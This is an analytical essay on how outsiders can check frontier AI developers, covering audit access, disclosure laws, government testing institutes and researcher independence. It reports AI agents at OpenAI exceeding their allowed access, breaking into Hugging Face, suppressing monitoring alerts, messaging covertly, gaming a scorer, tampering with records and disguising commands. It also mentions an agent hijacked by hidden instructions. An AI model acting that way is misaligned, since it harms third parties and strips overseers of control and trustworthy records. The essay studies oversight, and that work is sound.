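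White-box access makes the search for failures much faster. A tester can calculate, rather than guess, how each small change to a prompt would alter the answer. They can also change the activations (the numbers that pass between the model's layers) to provoke behaviour that ordinary prompts rarely trigger. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, helps expose hidden abilities. If a model fails a chemistry test but passes after training on a few dozen examples, it probably had most of the knowledge already. But methods for interpreting activations are still immature, so an auditor who finds no sign of deception inside a model has not proved that it is honest.

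None of this shows whether the company switched off its monitoring or ignored a warning. To find out, an auditor needs to see records and talk to people, and it matters a great deal who selects them. Mother Jones reports that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, argued in October 2026 that independent experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. In November, OpenAI announced that it would admit four outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it, though the limits differ by contract.

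Developers object that every extra person with deep access might leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer can reduce the risk by letting auditors run their tools remotely without downloading the model, or by having them work on secure premises under legal agreements. These arrangements protect the company reasonably well, but auditors tend to learn more than they are allowed to publish, so the public has to rely on their word.

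### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. It is the hardest part of a developer's work for outsiders to see, because no customers can complain, outside researchers can't send queries, and most safety documents appear only when a model goes on sale. A company may also run its internal models with fewer safeguards. For example, OpenAI switches some off when it tests a model's hacking skills, to measure everything the model can do.

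Outsiders had almost no way of knowing about the model that did most to cause the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes it as a research prototype comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that was also involved. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it, and the company never intended to release it, so an outsider could have tested every product OpenAI sold without encountering it.

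A rule that defines internal deployment narrowly, as staff using a model for the company's everyday work, would miss this case too. The agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, and the earlier warning signs came from training.

Developers don't always know what their own internal models are doing. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Even a regulator with full access to the alert system would not have seen any alerts the agents suppressed.

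### What developers choose to publish

The best-known measure of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a team led from Stanford University. For the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen companies on what they had made public about their flagship models. The 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each, cover how the company built the model, what the model can do and how people use it.

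The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave companies an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95. Among the largest developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and the effects of their models after release. The average fell partly because the index's team revised the indicators and added companies with low scores, including xAI.

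Those five developers average about 33 points, well below IBM, so the companies with the most powerful models disclose less than a company behind the frontier. Competition may explain some of this, because details of how a frontier model is built are worth more to a rival. The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company can earn a point for clearly describing a weak safeguard. The indicators also concern a flagship product, so readers could not have used them to learn about OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

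### What California and New York require

Two state laws make some disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a safety framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days;
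- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

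SB 53's duty to report on internal use is unusual because it covers models the company has never released. But the developer summarises its own assessments, so the summaries will omit any danger it did not look for. The law does not require an independent audit. California also exempts these summaries and incident reports from its public records law. From 2027, the emergency office will publish an annual account with the companies' names removed.

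The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. So does harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

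On the public facts, the Hugging Face breach fits only the last of these at all well. The agents tried to fool an automated scorer and tamper with their own records, but they did so during a test of hacking rather than deception. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An attack on another company's servers that lasted about two and a half days and hurt no one might not be reportable.

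New York's law is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report after they determine that an incident has occurred. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline helps only once a company has noticed something, and in both states poor monitoring delays the duty to report.

Published frameworks give outsiders a text to hold a company to. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI rejected the claim. The group would have had much less basis for its argument without a published framework and a law backing it.

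### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest account of who noticed what before and after the breach, but outsiders have confirmed only parts of it.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| May | Agents leave notes for one another in an internal software library and get internet access they should not have. Late in the month, an internal team sees some of this. |
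| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 4–7 | The library crashes. Staff find that agents have taken administrator control, rebuild it, and let cyber tests resume on July 7. |
| July 8–13 | Agents set up a new message board, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident. |
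| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| July 19 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The two companies compare evidence and connect the cases. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part publicly. |

The first internet access that OpenAI has dated occurred on May 26, 55 days before the discovery on July 20. OpenAI had much of the evidence by early July, but the people who needed it did not have all of it. Staff who answered the June alert knew that agents were using the library as a message board. When the library crashed a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the board or see why it mattered. If a regulator had called those leaders on July 6, they could have given an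 honest but badly incomplete answer.

OpenAI had monitored its models' written reasoning mainly when staff used coding agents, and much less during research runs. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. No outsider has publicly tested that claim.

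There is also a dispute about how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The technical report gives OpenAI's July 19 alert as the start. The two accounts may refer to different things, because the alert concerned OpenAI's systems and the company needed Hugging Face's evidence to identify the outside attack. Outsiders cannot settle the point without the internal logs.

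### Six days on site

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days in total. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data.

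The extra days gave the researchers access to more records. During the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample could show how the attack unfolded, but not how many agents found the message board and stayed out of the attack. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a broader search for any agent that had used the board. The researchers estimate that they ended up with a little over 90% of the relevant activity. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

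OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions and a period from June 26 to July 13. This scope excluded the warnings in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's safeguards, investigation and repairs. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's infrastructure, and they couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from accessing. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that nothing removed was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30.

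There was also far too much to read. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. If each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all.

The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR reports that they made mistakes the researchers did not catch for some time, including overlooking a large amount of data, and that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The researchers saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they were not confident they would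 have noticed.

In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised which command it was running. The examples the researchers found were small and obvious, but the researchers could not rule out that other agents had successfully erased evidence. Even complete access to the logs might therefore not have given a complete history.

Critics have made some of these limits sound worse than they were. At a panel reported in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier complained that the investigators were unpaid, lacked some files and relied on $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. METR's policy is to refuse payment for such work, and it says OpenAI shared more data whenever it asked. Frazier's stronger objection is that the public still doesn't know how far the agents got into OpenAI's own systems.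 OpenAI has published its own account, which the investigators had no mandate to check.

### If Hugging Face had said nothing

If Hugging Face had kept quiet, OpenAI would probably still have learned that something was wrong. OpenAI's own tools raised the alert on July 19, and the search that followed found Hugging Face's credentials. Linking the cases would have been harder without Hugging Face's investigation, because Hugging Face recognised the stolen credentials and had found an OpenAI server name in its own records. Even so, two companies would likely have known within days or weeks.

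The public might have gone much longer without learning of the breach. SB 53 may not have required a report, and any report would have gone to a state office in confidence. OpenAI might have disclosed the breach voluntarily, as it has done with several later discoveries, but those disclosures came after the breach was widely known. Anthropic also searched its old test records only after OpenAI's announcement, and found intrusions that neither it nor the public had known about.

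Earlier incidents suggest that disclosure is slower when no victim speaks up. In May, OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face's site, which the company considers unrelated to the July attack. The May episode appears in the August technical report, about three months later. These examples are few and biased, since nobody can count the incidents that remain secret, but they suggest that outsiders learned much of what they now know sooner because a victim came forward.

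### California's suit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to state investigators that its agents escaped its control more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, NPR reports. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also describes unauthorised access to software repositories, websites and government databases, including non-public data on Australian government sites in June.

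California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices, discouraging employees from raising concerns and obstructing the investigation. The state's two claims rely on its general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It seeks civil penalties, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order to change the company's practices. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has shared information constructively. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations.

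Unlike independent researchers, California could use subpoenas to compel OpenAI to produce evidence. Yet in the passage of its complaint quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state says it received little beyond public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Attorney General Rob Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound comparable, but the 80 are cases the company reported, not all confirmed cyberattacks. The state admits that OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about them. Some may have been as serious as the July breach, and others brief escapes that harmed nobody.

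## Whether governments have the capacity to check

California can compel OpenAI to hand over records, but the state also needs people who can understand them. State capacity here means the staff, money, computing power, secure facilities and dependable access that a government needs to examine a frontier model for itself. A government can have this capacity without legal authority, or the reverse. UK AISI can find a flaw in an unreleased model but can't order the company to fix it, and a court that can issue the order has no way to test the model.

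Secure facilities matter because testing whether a model could help build a nerve agent, for example, requires knowledge that should not leak, and because no developer will send unreleased weights to an ordinary office. Access to a model is dependable if neither the company nor a politician can withdraw it when the results are unwelcome.

### Three public bodies

UK AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, according to a September 2026 opinion column in Mint. The column also says the institute received £240 million in 2025, which probably covers several years. The American centre, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, UK AISI has almost six times as much money as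 CAISI and more than three times as many staff. The budget ratios differ because Transformer also counts a $10 million government loan that CAISI is spending over two years. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is both a regulator and a technical body. In 2025 the Commission reported that the office had more than 125 staff, but that figure covers all of the office's work, including research funding and industrial policy, so it is not comparable with the British count of technical staff.

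| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual money | About £66 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from the loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Over 100 technical | Less than a third of UK AISI's | Over 125 in 2025, for all its work |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power to demand it, from August 2026 |
| Power over a release | None of its own | None of its own | The Commission can have a model restricted or recalled |

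Anthropic spent roughly $109 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of CAISSI's annual appropriation in a little over two hours and UK AISI's budget in less than a day. The comparison somewhat overstates the governments' disadvantage, because Anthropic's money goes on training models and serving customers, which testers don't have to do.

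An agency's budget is better judged against the cost of a thorough check. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI used $400,000 of computing credits. CAISI's $10 million would cover the computing for 25 investigations on that scale, with nothing left for salaries.

Checks are also taking more work. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to look only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can reach the right result after making a serious mistake along the way, so testers now need to examine every step, and they still have no standard way to do it.

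### Testing by agreement

UK AISI and CAISI see unreleased models because companies agree to it. Typically, a company gives the testers a near-final version before launch, sometimes with its filters off. The testers try to make the model do dangerous things, such as break into a practice network, and look for ways around its safeguards. They send their findings to the company, which decides what to fix, whether to postpone the launch and how much to disclose in the system card, the document it publishes with a new model.

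OpenAI described one such collaboration in September 2025. The American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. In about half of their attempts, the testers could take control of the agent's computer by combining the flaws with hidden instructions that hijack the agent. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

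By mid-2026, the British institute was far more visible than the American centre. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable, its two strongest model lines, each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. The companies' own tests had presumably missed these vulnerabilities or failed to show how serious they were. This is only weak evidence that the British institute is more skilled, because companies choose what to print in system cards and the American centre may do classified work that no card would mention. Still, the public can learn more from the British tests than from the American ones, which reveal very little.

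If a company declines to give access before launch, neither institute can require it. The testers can wait for the launch and buy access like any other customer, but by then the company may already be selling a model with a dangerous ability. They cannot examine a model that the company uses only internally.

A company that refuses government testing does run some risk that its next launch will be delayed. The US administration has blocked or delayed several models since an executive order of June 2026 created a nominally voluntary testing programme.

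### The American centre in 2026

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. Four days later the administration, then in a dispute with Anthropic, pushed him out over his ties to the company, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the administration did not disclose why. Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been acting director since.

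Officials also limited what the centre could publish. In May, White House officials had it remove an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the executive order. Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of model testing. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, lobbied to preserve the centre's role.

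Accounts differ on how much work continued. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who co-wrote the entity-based proposal described earlier, cited reports of a stop-work order in *What Should Be Done*, a June post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The order reportedly barred staff even from contacting other agencies for much of the crisis over Mythos. The Journal's sources said the centre was still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies, and two people familiar with its work gave Transformer a similar account. Ball was relaying other people's reporting, so it seems more likely that testing continued privately, though the order may have applied for only part of the period.

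In August, the Commerce Department removed an explicit ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to an October letter from the Office of Senator Wyden (2026). The letter is mainly about census and economic data, but it lists NIST, which is part of the department, among the agencies whose work the change could affect.

The centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, follows an order Trump signed on September 29 telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its job is still to test models and develop standards.

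On October 12, the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials described the arrangement more loosely to the Associated Press, saying the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

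### Independence or influence

Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that working more closely with the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The centre had little independence to lose. No statute protects it, and the White House had already removed a director and halted the reports while the staff formally answered to the Commerce Department. Being outside the White House had not given it influence either. Transformer describes it as only peripherally involved in June, when the administration blocked Anthropic's models and delayed GPT-5.6. The people with influence were cabinet secretaries, White House aides and business leaders with access to the president.

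The UK also offers a precedent for the hopeful view. Jade Leung is both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. In 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. These ties seem to have given UK AISI influence without preventing companies from publishing its findings in their system cards.

The ban on publication is therefore more worrying than the new reporting line. When the centre published its assessments, outsiders could compare them with what the government did. If officials now overrule the testers, or persuade them to soften a finding, nobody outside government is likely to know. The centre's prominence hasn't brought it obvious benefits yet. In November it still had a $10 million allocation and no permanent director.

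### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. The committee coordinates federal policy and does not replace CAISI as a tester. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three vice chairs: the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the Office of Personnel Management. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has 120 days to report to the president on AI risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the dangers of excessive regulation.

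Under its reported charter, the committee is also to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. Such a duty could cover incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which California's narrower definition might miss. It would also give the government's testers real cases to study. But the committee can only recommend such a law, and Congress would have to pass it.

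Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge means safety is handled in secret and at the executive's discretion, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Representative Lori Trahan objects that the committee has no lasting strategy backed by Congress. Both criticisms are fair, though security officials have classified knowledge and secure facilities that a small civilian centre lacks.

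The administration has also left the purpose of government testing unclear. Six companies have signed the White House Accord, a one-page voluntary pledge. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the pledge includes independent external auditors. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises. CAISSI would be an obvious candidate to check the auditors' work, but it would need more staff and permission to publish.

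### Who could test Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Every government had reason to ask what such a model could do to its hospitals and power stations, but Anthropic decided which governments could find out.

Few governments got early access. UK AISI did, according to Mint, although it had no legal right to it. The United States had its own channel through the American centre, whose relationship with Anthropic dated from the Biden administration. The European Commission could ask for access, but its power to demand it for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2. That power covers only models placed on the EU market, which might not include a preview for chosen partners. Countries with neither an agreement nor a testing institute had to rely on what Anthropic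 published and what their allies were willing to share.

In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. Such an order would also shut out an allied government's testers unless it made an exception for them. UK AISI may be the best-funded testing body in the world, but it can't count on access, which depends on both the company's goodwill and the US government's willingness to allow it.

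American testers were not much better placed to affect the decision. According to Transformer, Fall reportedly had a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. The results appear to have had little influence. In this case the government had skilled testers, access to the model and the legal power to block it, but no procedure requiring the people using that power to listen to the testers.

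Anthropic's choice is partly defensible. Someone had to decide who could use a powerful hacking tool, and giving it to every government that asked would have helped some of them attack others. But a company has commercial and political reasons to favour certain governments, and a government without access may not learn that its systems are at risk until criminals have a similar model. Sharing test results more widely than the model would reduce this problem, although detailed results can also help attackers.

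### A law for the centre

The most advanced proposal in Congress is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the American centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only sets a limit, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill each year.

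The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient, and offered and then withdrew an amendment to raise that to $100 million. A House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire, and admitted that nobody yet knows the right number.

A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit people who want a stable job. But a law that merely described the centre's functions would not have saved Burns's job or kept the reports public in 2026. To do that, Congress would have to limit the reasons for dismissing a director and require publication by a deadline, with an exception for details that would help an attacker. Courts might not uphold the limit on dismissal, since presidents have long contested such restrictions. The duty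 to publish therefore looks like the more reliable protection.

Some lawmakers would also move the centre out of NIST. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, and that aim can conflict with issuing a warning that delays a profitable product. Transformer reports that lawmakers have considered the Energy, State and War departments. Energy has the strongest case on capacity because it already has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But moving the centre would not by itself give it influence, and the reorganisation could take a year and lead several of its best people to leave.

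### Pay, secondments and computing power

Higher pay would help governments compete for the few hundred or few thousand people who understand frontier models well. UK AISI has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many of its staff took a pay cut to join, so salary isn't the only thing that attracts them. But it still limits how many specialists a government can afford. If each costs $400,000 a year including overheads, the $20 million in the House bill would pay for fifty and leave nothing for computing. A budget of $100 million would pay for a hundred and leave $60 million.

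Secondments, in which a company or university lends staff for a year or two, are cheaper and bring recent knowledge of how laboratories work. But a person who expects to return to a developer may hesitate to embarrass it. A government can reduce this risk by keeping seconded staff away from their own employer's models, though with only a handful of frontier developers, this rules out much of the useful work. Burns's dismissal suggests that officials may also treat experience at one company as disloyalty, which would exclude many of the people best able to do the job.

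Government-owned computing power would be of limited help in testing closed models before release, because the developer normally runs the model on its own hardware. It would be more useful for retraining open-weight models to look for hidden abilities, and for analysing a company's logs without depending on that company's credits or AI. METR's investigators at OpenAI depended on both, whereas a government with its own chips could have run a different model as a check.

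None of these measures guarantees access. A well-paid team with a supercomputer still needs the company to provide the model early enough for the team to finish its work before launch. If governments want dependable access, they have to write it into law or make it a condition of something the companies want, such as public contracts.

### Whether governments can keep up

Sceptics say that developers improve their models every few months, pay staff far more than governments can, and spend as much in a day as a testing institute does in a year. By the time officials have understood one model, the company has replaced it. On this view, a public tester can only produce late, shallow reports that make the public feel safer than it is.

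Small teams have a better record than their size suggests. The American centre found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent on a tiny fraction of OpenAI's budget. UK AISI's hundred or so specialists keep finding vulnerabilities in models from much larger companies. Three METR researchers established the scale of the Hugging Face attack in six days. Finding a serious flaw usually takes far fewer resources than building the system that contains it, and a tester needs only one example to prove that a safeguard fails.

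Showing that a model is safe takes far more testing than finding flaws, so the difference in resources between governments and companies does matter there. A government should be able to keep up with the search for flaws, but it would be rash to treat a clean result from a short test as approval. The sceptics are also right about timing, because even a skilled team that receives a model a week before launch will miss things it might have found in two months.

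The sceptics put too much weight on technical skill, at least in the American case. The centre had respected experts, including its head of safety, Paul Christiano, who had previously led alignment research at OpenAI. Its worst problems in 2026 came from officials who dismissed its director, stopped its reports and left it out of decisions, none of which a larger budget would have prevented.

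## How far outside researchers depend on the companies

No government official can order a university or a non-profit such as METR to withdraw a report, but much of what outside researchers need belongs to the companies they study.

| What outsiders need | How the need could distort their findings |
|---|---|
| Computing power | They test ideas on small models and can't check whether the results hold for large ones |
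| Access to models | They avoid tests that might annoy a company or cost them their accounts |
| Money | They soften criticism to please a funder, or funders pass over the critics |
| Careers | They hold back because they hope to work at a developer or have friends there |

Researchers can buy computing power, but METR could not have bought OpenAI's unreleased prototype. Needing computing power and unreleased models can also skew research by influencing which questions people study, even if no single finding is false. There is better evidence for this effect than for researchers distorting their results.

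### The compute and talent divide

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) compares companies and universities on hiring, publications and model size. The increase in new AI PhDs going into industry, described earlier, started from only about 21% in 2004. Companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, when the average industry model was 29 times the size of the average academic one. Publishing changed less. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

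These figures are several years old, but the gap has not closed. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributes nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60% in 2023. Universities still produced more of the most cited research than industry did.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that as the compute gap between companies and universities widened, purely academic teams became rarer in the fields that need the most computing power, especially research on large general models. Academics also turned increasingly to open models that companies had already trained. The timing doesn't prove that a lack of chips caused these changes, since researchers may also have followed the best-paid jobs or the most interesting models, but the size of the gap makes it a likely cause. A university group with a generous allocation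 of 100 H100 chips would have about 1/17,000 of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using in December 2025.

Researchers need computing power even if they never train a model. METR's review of the Hugging Face attack, for example, depended on $400,000 of OpenAI's credits. Kevin Frazier, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, calls this a "tokenocracy", in which only people with AI credits or chips can do the research that holds developers to account.

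### What company papers leave out

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It classes 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as safety or reliability research. It also compares the output of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six leading US universities.

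The companies increasingly focused on work done before release, such as testing models and training them to follow human intentions, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on medicine, finance, misinformation, addictive or persuasive features, false answers and copyright.

Publishing on several of those subjects could expose a company to lawsuits or hurt its sales, which would give it a reason not to publish. The study cannot show that this was the motive. Companies may specialise in alignment because they have the models and staff for it, and they may study false answers extensively without publishing the results. Counting papers also gives trivial and important ones the same weight.

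Universities can't easily fill the gaps, because the best evidence about how people use AI systems is in the companies' records. To find out whether a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it, for example, a researcher would ideally follow real users over months. The developer has those users' conversations but must protect their privacy. Strauss and colleagues therefore recommend giving outside researchers more access to data on models in use.

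### Account bans and the proposed safe harbour

Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Researchers who want to know how easily criminals could bypass them have to try it themselves, and automated monitoring can't reliably tell the researchers from the criminals. If the company suspends a researcher's account, the project may end halfway. Researchers may also fear being sued under laws against hacking or bypassing technical protections.

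*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that these risks discourage legitimate testing. In one known case, the image-generator company Midjourney repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was investigating whether its generator reproduced images from films. Nobody can count the studies that researchers never began, so the evidence for a wider effect is mainly researchers' own accounts of their fears.

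Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two commitments:

- **Legal protection.** The company promises not to sue over research that people do in good faith and in line with its published rules for reporting flaws.
- **Protection of accounts.** The company doesn't suspend researchers for this work. It could let universities or another trusted body vet them in advance, or offer an appeal that explains each suspension and restores accounts closed in error.

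Suppose a doctoral student sends a chatbot thousands of prompts about self-harm. Under the scheme, her university would have registered the project, so she would not lose her account over an automated warning. She would report any serious flaw privately, give the company time to fix it and then publish, without fear of being sued for breaking the terms of service.

Some companies run programmes that give selected researchers access or credits. Longpre and colleagues consider these a poor substitute because the company chooses who takes part. The safe harbour they propose carries a similar risk if only famous universities can vet researchers. It also gives no access to anything the company hasn't released. Still, it would place little burden on a developer, and it would make ordinary testing of public products depend much less on the company's goodwill.

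### Where METR's money comes from

The effect of funding on results is well documented in medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, found that studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely than other studies to report that a drug or device worked. AI evaluation has no comparable body of evidence.

Outside researchers have sometimes disclosed company funding poorly. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a mathematics test, with OpenAI's money and was criticised for disclosing this late, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's reported score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had finished its own evaluation. The late disclosure damaged confidence in the test even though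 nobody had shown the score to be wrong.

METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and UK AISI, and it has a small contract with the EU AI Office. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). Donors may spread a commitment over several years, so comparing the two figures probably overstates the growth in METR's annual income.

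METR accepts large numbers of free tokens from the companies, which it uses to run their models. With $71 million, it could probably buy many of these tokens if it had to, though not access to unreleased models.

METR also has many personal ties to the developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that its staff also include former Anthropic employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many people with such ties. Applying those rules to AI would also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes explains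 that METR has to compete with the developers for staff because judging a company's safety case requires detailed knowledge of current training methods.

### The alleged link to Anthropic

The writer Kevin Bass makes the more serious accusation that Anthropic's investors indirectly pay for its evaluator. His argument has three steps, and the evidence gets weaker at each one.

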